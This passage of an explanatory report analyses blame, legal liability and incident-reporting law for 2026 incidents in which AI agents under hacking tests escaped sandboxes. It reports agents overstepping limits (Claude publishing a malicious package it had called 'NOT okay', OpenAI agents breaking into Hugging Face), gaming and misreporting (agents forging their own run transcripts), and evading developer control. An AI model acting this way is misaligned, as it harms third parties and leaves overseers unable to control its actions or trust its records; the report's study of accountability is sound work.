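Anthropic had the most control. It trained the model, wrote the prompt, switched off safeguards that it says would have blocked the attack, and could have tested the connection or monitored the run. It could not have foreseen Claude's exact plan, but it had already described milder forms of recklessness in its models. Anthropic explains that developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. That uncertainty is a reason to check the containment more carefully, so it can't excuse not checking.

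Irregular, the contractor, supplied the environment and was in the best position to know whether it was connected to the internet. How much else Irregular could have foreseen depends on whether its designers intended agents to publish a package under the unclaimed name, and neither company has disclosed whether they did. If they did, they could foresee almost exactly what Claude did and had a clear duty to make sure that it could reach only a simulated registry. If they did not, Claude's plan was harder to foresee, though the open connection was still a problem. Irregular had no control over how Anthropic trained the model.

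The individual engineers are hard to judge because the public doesn't know what they were told. Someone wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access. That mistake was probably negligent if nobody had confirmed the claim, but it may not have been if the writer had good reason to rely on a colleague or on Irregular. An engineer also has limited control over a test that customers expect to be finished in two or three days, and the people who agree to such deadlines bear more of the responsibility for rushed work. Blaming one engineer for the setting would create the kind of crumple zone that Elish describes.

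The operators of PyPI, the package registry, could foresee that people would upload malware, and their security systems removed this package within about an hour. They had no way of knowing that it came from an AI company's test. They could make it harder to open an account, but that would also hinder the many programmers who publish legitimate software there. Open registration contributed to the incident, but that is not a good reason to blame PyPI.

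The security vendor whose scanner leaked its credentials bears more responsibility, since its business is running code that may be malicious. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. This was careless, but it does not reduce Anthropic's responsibility for sending malware to strangers.

The model is the hardest case. Early in the run, Claude reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and called this "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When real scanners installed the package, Claude took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Nissenbaum's comparison to a bullet doesn't fit Claude very well,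 because Claude's output stated the harm and the objection to it before Claude went ahead.

Whether this makes the model blameworthy depends on what blame means. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that some philosophers in this debate are asking whether a machine can deserve punishment, while others are asking whether it can explain and justify its conduct. Punishing Claude would not compensate the vendor, and it is unclear what punishment would mean to Claude. Claude can produce explanations, but in Anthropic's experiments its answers about what it believed changed with the wording of the question, so its accounts of its own reasons are unreliable.

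Even if the model deserved some blame, that would not reduce the blame the people deserve, because blame, like causation, does not have to be divided into shares that add up to 100%.

Anthropic therefore bears the most responsibility for this incident, and Irregular probably comes second, although a record of what the companies told each other could change that order. Matthias's responsibility gap is small here. The model's plan was unpredictable, but the network was an ordinary one that people could have tested. The gap would be wider if an agent escaped after its operators had checked the environment carefully, monitored it and heeded every warning, but no major incident of 2026 fit that description.

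### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic's promise to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" is a good response to the problem of many hands. When two companies share a task, each can wait for the other to act, but a company that acts as if it were solely responsible will not wait. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the promise addresses the gap in active responsibility.

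Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and possibly impose consequences. Anthropic was only partly accountable in this sense, because it chose which facts to publish and nobody outside the company could compel it to answer questions. It did ask METR for an independent review, with access to the transcripts, but METR can't penalise the company. Thompson warns that when a leader "takes responsibility", the leader often suffers few consequences and the search for others who were responsible ends early.

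The word "alone" is also a problem for Irregular's other customers. Irregular ran tests for several developers, and the same kind of failure affected at least four of them. If each developer fixed only its own procedures, the other customers would still be exposed to whatever had gone wrong at Irregular. They needed to know what Irregular had done, even if Anthropic was generous in not dwelling on it.

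### "The AI went rogue" and "it was only a misconfiguration"

In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents were still trying to pass their tests, but news reports often described them as rogue, which suggests they had abandoned their task for goals of their own. Calling them rogue also leaves out the people who set the task, trained the model, switched off the safeguards and failed to monitor the run. This is what Nissenbaum meant by using the computer as a scapegoat.

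Calling an incident "only a misconfiguration" makes the opposite mistake by leaving out the model. An open connection does not explain why Claude took more than 1,300 actions in carrying out a plan it had said would be wrong if the internet was real. The phrase also leaves out the people who chose the setting or could have checked it. It treats the error as one of Nissenbaum's inevitable bugs, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the line between inevitable and negligent errors moves as tools and professional norms improve. Before July 2026, an evaluator who didn't check whether an offline test was really offline might have argued that few people in the field routinely did, but that excuse would be much weaker now.

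## Who is legally liable when a model under test breaks into a system?

A person who broke into Hugging Face's servers by hand would have committed a crime, and Hugging Face could have sued them for its losses. When a model breaks in during a test, a prosecutor has a harder case, because hacking laws depend on what a person intended, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Civil law depends less on intent, but it mainly compensates for injuries and damaged property, and Hugging Face mostly lost time, money and secrecy. By early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on liability for any of the year's incidents.

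### Whose intent counts?

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Congress wrote the law with human hackers in mind, and no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest a way around the problem. Another part of the CFAA covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". The lawyers argue that a company could be reckless if it told a highly capable model to exploit vulnerabilities, switched off its safeguards and left it some connection to the internet. They may be right about recklessness, but that standard applies only to the damage. A prosecutor would still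 have to prove that someone intended the unauthorised access.

The court cases they cite have the same limitation. They involve deliberate acts, but nobody is known to have deliberately sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker had deliberately sent the software update that caused the damage.

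The agents came closest to having the required state of mind, since at least one recognised that it was not authorised to attack Hugging Face. But a model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor can't charge it, and no court has treated a model's reasoning as its developer's knowledge. US law can attribute an employee's intent to the company, but only if some employee had the required intent. OpenAI's employees intended the agents to break into only the test's own targets, which OpenAI was entitled to attack.

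In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who makes a computer do something "with intent to secure access to any program or data held in any computer", if that access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so the offence does not require a person to have chosen the target. An evaluator who starts a hacking test meets much of this definition, but lacks the intent to gain access that they know to be unauthorised.

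The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) says the Act may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can hack. Recklessly impairing a computer is an offence under the Act, but it also requires the person to know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. The order may affect which cases prosecutors bring, but it doesn't change what they have to prove.

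### Carrying on after a warning

A warning can give an operator the knowledge needed for intent, depending on what it reveals. If an operator learns that agents are inside a stranger's server and chooses to let them continue, a court could well find intent. An operator who has learned only that the agents have reached the internet may be careless in continuing, but does not yet know that they are breaking into anything.

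Wilful blindness falls between these cases, and US courts can treat it as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from another law firm, suggests this could apply to a company that deploys highly capable agents while deliberately not asking how they get their results.

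OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet in May, and in June had seen them using the package service to reach other systems. These observations are good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble. They are weaker evidence of a crime, because no public information shows that anyone knew about the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening, or took steps to avoid finding out. Failing to investigate properly does not meet the Supreme Court's test.

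The law firm Alston & Bird thought intent would be hard to prove when an agent does something its operator could not have anticipated. But it assumed there had been no similar incidents before, and said that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. The firm published this in July, before OpenAI disclosed the earlier alerts, so the assumption no longer holds for OpenAI.

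Other earlier intrusions have since emerged, including one in June at Australia's Department of Health (Holmes, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*). Any intrusion that OpenAI had not noticed can only support an argument that the company was negligent in missing it, because it can't show what the company knew at the time.

A system's owner who tells a developer to stop would have a stronger case, although the law on this is unsettled. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser entered customers' Amazon accounts with their consent and, according to Amazon, continued after Amazon had revoked permission. A trial court granted a preliminary injunction, relying largely on the revocation rather than on whether a person had directed each visit. But an appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on a claim, according to Independent Tribune's *When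 AI goes rogue*. Hugging Face could not have told OpenAI to stop anyway, because it didn't know the agents were OpenAI's.

### A negligence claim by Hugging Face

The CFAA also lets victims sue. A successful claimant can recover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, which is most of what Hugging Face is known to have spent. But the claimant must prove a violation, including intent, and the Act rules out civil claims for negligent software design. A separate negligence claim would not require proof of intent, but it may not cover the same losses.

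If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law recognises.

Duty may be the hardest of these to prove. People generally owe strangers reasonable care not to injure them or damage their property, but courts are reluctant to extend this duty to purely financial losses, since one mistake can cost thousands of people money. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that local businesses could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. Hugging Face has a better argument than those businesses, because the agents ran commands on its machines, which it then had to rebuild. OpenAI could reply that the machines still worked and that Hugging Face lost only the money it spent on the clean-up.

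To decide whether OpenAI breached its duty, a court could use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that monitoring the agents live would have cost $200,000, that running them unwatched carried a 5% chance of an intrusion, and that an intrusion would cost outsiders $10 million. The expected loss is $500,000, so leaving out the monitoring would be negligent. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out that monitoring would have stopped only some intrusions. Even so, a precaution that costs far less than the harm it is likely to prevent is hard to justify skipping.

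Expert witnesses would probably disagree about what reasonable care required. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI now at the AI Now Institute, who calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and says this one was not truly sealed because it was connected to a package service. Khlaaf previously audited systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. OpenAI could answer that other developers ran tests in much the same way, and Booth reports that no law governed the security of models used only inside a company. Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though few other owners carried them.

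Causation requires that OpenAI's conduct led to the harm and that the harm was foreseeable. The first part is simple to show, because the July attack would not have happened if OpenAI had not resumed its tests on the 7th. On foreseeability, OpenAI's best defence is that nobody could have predicted the zero-day that let the agents out.

This defence is weaker than it sounds. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. OpenAI had given agents the job of exploiting software flaws, and by 5 July it knew that they had taken over the package service. It could therefore have expected them to look for another flaw, even if it could not have known which one they would find. The defence would have been more persuasive for the first takeover in June. It also doesn't explain why nobody was watching the agents when they got out.

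There were other reasons to expect trouble. ExploitGym, published in May, documented that agents went beyond the vulnerabilities they had been assigned, and *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that OpenAI staff co-wrote ExploitGym. An anonymous OpenAI employee also told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted on its own. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The law leaves other defences open, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

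Hugging Face was arguably at fault too, because its dataset system had weaknesses and an intruder could reach so much else from there. In a negligence case, California courts compare the fault of everyone involved, though someone who breaks in deliberately usually can't reduce what they owe by blaming poor security. If Hugging Face proved a loss of $10 million and the court put 70% of the fault on OpenAI, 20% on Hugging Face and 10% on the users who had exposed their credentials, Hugging Face could recover $8 million. OpenAI would have to pay the full $8 million and could then try to recover the users' $1 million share from them.

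On the facts made public so far, Hugging Face could probably prove that OpenAI was careless and that the carelessness led to the intrusion. It is much less certain that Hugging Face could recover its clean-up costs in a negligence claim.

### Three ways around proving carelessness

US courts apply strict liability to uncommon activities with a serious risk that reasonable care can't remove, and blasting with explosives is the standard example. Whoever carries out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. A hacking test with safeguards off might meet both conditions, and a developer who argued that no sandbox can hold such a model would be helping the claimant. But the rule mainly covers physical harm, and Hugging Face suffered little or none. Courts have also been slow to add new activities. In England, the related rule for dangerous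 things that escape from someone's land protects neighbouring land, so it would not help a company whose servers were hacked.

Hugging Face could instead argue that OpenAI is liable for its agents as an employer is for its employees. Employers are liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even against instructions, if the employees were still trying to do the job. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test they had been given, so the comparison is natural. But the rule assumes that the employee is a person who can commit a wrong, and the American Law Institute's influential summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a court follows that summary, Hugging Face would still have to prove what OpenAI's people did wrong. If a court instead attributed a model's knowledge to its developer, the agents' reasoning would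 become strong evidence against OpenAI.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause, and it protects bystanders as well as customers. It fits the July attack badly, because it does not usually cover a company's costs, and because most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, but with the cyber classifiers switched off for the test. OpenAI could argue that this version was not the product it sold. Product liability would fit better if a released model, in normal use, broke into a system and destroyed a stranger's files.

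### The new EU rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

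Under the directive, only individuals can claim for their own losses, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A hobbyist might have a claim if an agent deleted their personal files, but probably not if it only copied them, which is mostly what the agents at Hugging Face did.

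The directive would probably not have covered the July attack even if it had already been in force, because it applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, and a company has arguably done neither with an internal research model. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might try this defence if its model exploited a zero-day vulnerability, but the relevant defect could be the model's tendency to attack third parties, which developers already knew about.

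The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a developer's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies in the EU therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence rules, which differ by country.

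Data protection law may also create liability when agents take personal data. The Record notes that Anthropic's most serious incident created legal risks under British and European data protection rules for both Anthropic and the company attacked. A victim may therefore have to answer to its own users while trying to recover its losses from the developer.

### What a contract can and cannot move

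A developer and an evaluator can agree in advance who pays if a test goes wrong. The evaluator might promise that the environment is sealed and agree to reimburse the developer, usually up to a limit, if it is not (an indemnity). The contract can also require insurance and specify who checks the network and who can stop a run.

The contract between the developer and the evaluator doesn't bind the company that the agent breaks into, because that company never signed it. Suppose the company wins $2 million from the developer, and the evaluator has agreed to cover such losses up to $500,000. The developer must pay the full $2 million and can then recover $500,000 from the evaluator, leaving it with a loss of $1.5 million. If the evaluator has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the full loss. The victim could also sue the evaluator, which could not use the contract's $500,000 limit as a defense.

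A contract can't authorise the intrusion either. Irregular could permit Claude to attack Irregular's simulated companies, but only the owner of a real system can permit an attack on it.

Anthropic and Irregular have not published their contract, so outsiders don't know how they divided the cost. Anthropic's promise to act "as if the responsibility were ours alone" would not stop it from claiming money back from Irregular. The division matters for safety because the company that expects to pay has more reason to check the network. A small evaluator with a low liability limit may have too little reason to check, even if it is better placed to find the mistake.

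### Lawsuits and investigations up to December 2026

Hugging Face reported the attack to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Booth. The FBI declined to comment on 23 July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). No criminal charge over the incidents had become public by early December.

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after OpenAI's disclosure that he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record. He asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records and to provide $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). These requests were not a legal claim, and the sum does not indicate how much Hugging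 Face lost. No settlement between the companies has become public. Anthropic and Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about whether the organisations in Anthropic's incidents were considering legal action.

On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first known lawsuit over the attack. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly "causes to be accessed" a computer without permission. This wording is easier to apply to a developer than the CFAA's, because the developer need not have accessed the computer itself, but it still requires knowledge. LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging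 Face hack*).

LASST was not hacked, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who lost money through an unlawful business practice ask a court to stop it. LASST wants an injunction, not damages. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. Whether this gives it the right to sue is an obvious point for OpenAI to challenge. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Even if LASST loses, the case could be useful if it forces OpenAI to hand over internal messages about what its staff knew.

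California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its testing. Bonta does not need to show that the state lost money. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times (Stanciuc 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

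Public nuisance law traditionally covered problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads, and US courts disagree about how far it extends. California's courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. Bonta will have to persuade a court that careless AI testing threatens the public at large, not just a few companies.

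The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and pay $2,500 for each violation. The size of the fine depends on what counts as a violation. If each of eighty escapes counted, the fine would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but if each of a million misled users counted, it would be $2.5 billion. The court order could matter more than the fine because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests. Neither lawsuit seeks compensation for Hugging Face.

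Politicians have also opened inquiries, which can uncover facts but can't award damages. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). Australia was investigating whether OpenAI's agents had entered government systems besides the health department's website.

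### Should developers pay regardless of fault?

Members of the US Congress have proposed a more direct rule in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If it became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A rule like this would help a company in Hugging Face's position most if it removed the need to prove carelessness and covered the cost of responding to an intrusion.

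One reason to favour strict liability is that victims can rarely find out what went wrong inside a developer. Even California's attorney general, who can subpoena documents, complains that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted files. A small company whose system was breached would probably learn less. Under a negligence rule, developers can also prepare their defence in advance. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards before making it, because a record of the risk assessment can help defeat a claim of recklessness. Keeping such records can make people think harder, but it can also protect a company whose precautions failed. Under strict liability, the company could avoid liability only by preventing the intrusion.

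Strict liability would also give developers a reason to consider how many tests they run. Suppose a developer takes every precaution that is worth its cost, runs 10,000 tests and still causes two intrusions that cost $1 million each. The victims would bear the $2 million loss under a negligence rule. Strict liability would shift that loss to the developer, which would then run the riskiest tests only if what it learns is worth more than the expected harm. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) similarly argues, on grounds of fairness, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

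The most serious objection to strict liability is that it could discourage testing. If developers had to pay for every accident in a hacking test but not for harm after release, some would test less and release models they understood less well. Small evaluators might close because they couldn't get insurance, leaving developers to test their own models. In July, Anthropic admitted to intrusions that nobody else had traced to it, and strict liability might make developers slower to do the same. If a model caused a disaster that cost more than its developer was worth, the developer could not pay the full amount under either rule.

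Most of these objections are weaker against a narrow rule than a broad one. A legislature could require any developer that switches off a model's safeguards for a hacking test to pay the response costs of outsiders whose systems its agents break into, with a reduction if the outsider was careless. A leading developer can usually absorb these costs more easily than a startup whose database an agent has emptied. The rule would not give developers a financial reason to skip testing if they also had to pay for similar intrusions by released models. A rule for released models would be harder to design, because a customer may have told the model to attack or removed its safeguards.

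## Who must report an incident, and who investigates it?

Because a lawsuit can take years to establish what happened inside an AI company, legislators in three US states and the European Union have required developers to report serious incidents within days or weeks. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but a state official says it did not cover the attack. The public learned of the attack because both companies chose to disclose it, and the outside researchers who studied it needed OpenAI's permission.

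### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. All three apply to companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the definition covers four kinds of event:

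1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

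A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models (2025) adds deadlines and explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

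| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of event above | 15 days after discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
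| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

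The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois definition and deadline come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates its final passage, and the penalties come from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

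For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. California and New York can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer must still report incidents but faces no fine if it doesn't.

When a report is due also depends on what triggers the deadline. OpenAI's responders learned on 27 June that agents were using the package service to reach other systems. A company in that position could say in California that it had not yet discovered an incident, while a New York regulator could ask whether it knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Neither rule sets a deadline for detecting an incident. Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed until August, so even a 72-hour deadline would have started about seven months after the intrusion.

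The state laws put the reporting duty on the company that trained the model. Irregular had no duty to report the incidents in its tests, and AISI would have had none under these laws either. An evaluator is often the first to learn of an incident, so a developer's report may depend on how quickly the evaluator shares what it knows.

### Did the attack on Hugging Face count?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Cal OES official Jonathan Snow said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident.

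The fourth kind of incident doesn't require any injury, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so deceiving OpenAI during the test could still count as an incident, although the article says that the law excludes this kind of evaluation.

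Developers may also have to report incidents involving models they haven't released, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. A report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

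The main uncertainties are therefore whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed an increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that there might have been deception, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They considered the increased risk the hardest part to show, because the attack had injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

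The case for deception became stronger on 26 August, 16 days after Snow testified, when METR reported that agents had forged entries in the transcripts of their own runs. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which measures performance and is not a safety control. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated reasons for tampering concerned the scorer, not people. But OpenAI ran the test. Human or automated monitors would also read a transcript to find out what an agent had done, so an agent that can forge one to pass a test has also weakened the developer's monitoring.

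It is harder to decide whether the attack showed an increased catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the law's list. Only the scale of the harm was missing. They took over several of Hugging Face's clusters within hours, and a similar attack on a hospital network or a payments company could do far more damage. This seems a reasonable basis for finding an increased risk, but a court could consider the inference too speculative. OpenAI's argument against reporting was good in July but weaker by September.

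The EU's code of practice requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July. But the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market and excludes research and testing before release. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, so the legal duty might depend on the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In any case, the Commission could not impose fines under these rules until 2 August.

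### Why Anthropic's malicious package did not count

The incident involving Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was almost certainly not reportable under the state definition in SB 53. The package ran on real systems, but nobody was injured. The fourth kind of incident requires deception "against the frontier developer", and Anthropic found that the model never tried to conceal its actions.

The same wording excludes the AISI incident, because Mythos 5 deceived a stranger, not Anthropic. The definition also excludes the theft of a model's weights unless the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a leading model and the developer would not have to report it to California. Deleting a small company's records, as Opus 4.7 did, doesn't count either.

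SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, even if no incident was reportable. This could be more useful than the reporting duty in a case like OpenAI's, although each developer writes its own framework and has a reason to promise little.

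### Has anyone filed a report?

No company is known to have filed a critical safety incident report over any of the 2026 intrusions. None of the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED notes that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but that is not the same as a report under SB 53.

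A report could exist without the public knowing, because California exempts these reports from its public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals each year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first annual report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

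Members of the public, as well as developers, can report incidents confidentially through the online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review others. Hugging Face could have used the portal on 16 July, but it did not yet know whose models had attacked it. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. This could help staff like those who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring, but only if the danger they reported was catastrophic or the company had broken the law.

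In practice the public has relied on voluntary disclosure. In July, KQED warned that Google, Meta and other developers might have had similar cases despite their silence. Meta and Google later confirmed cases, Google only after a newspaper had reported the story. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

Voluntary disclosure can also put more open companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about their incidents than Meta or Google, and this has given critics, regulators and opposing lawyers more to use against them. A reporting duty that applied equally to every developer would reduce this disadvantage.

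### Should more incidents be reportable?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the current definition requires a company to know too much before it reports. It may take an investigation to establish whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident shows a greater risk to the public. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or expose a security failure. They also want agencies to have the power to demand details, since the state laws require little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

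Cal OES told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every security problem at an AI developer. If it did, a small agency could miss a serious case among hundreds of trivial ones. But OpenAI has told California about more than 80 losses of control in testing, and an agency could easily read 80 short notices. A company could send a brief notice first and a full account only of the worst cases, which would also let it focus on stopping an attack in progress.

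Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants SB 53 strengthened.

Illinois has gone further than California on audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first state law to require independent safety audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor each year, give it unredacted versions of the documents they publish, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its safety framework, including its procedure for handling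 incidents, but doesn't have to find out why a particular incident happened.

### METR and Redwood's terms at OpenAI

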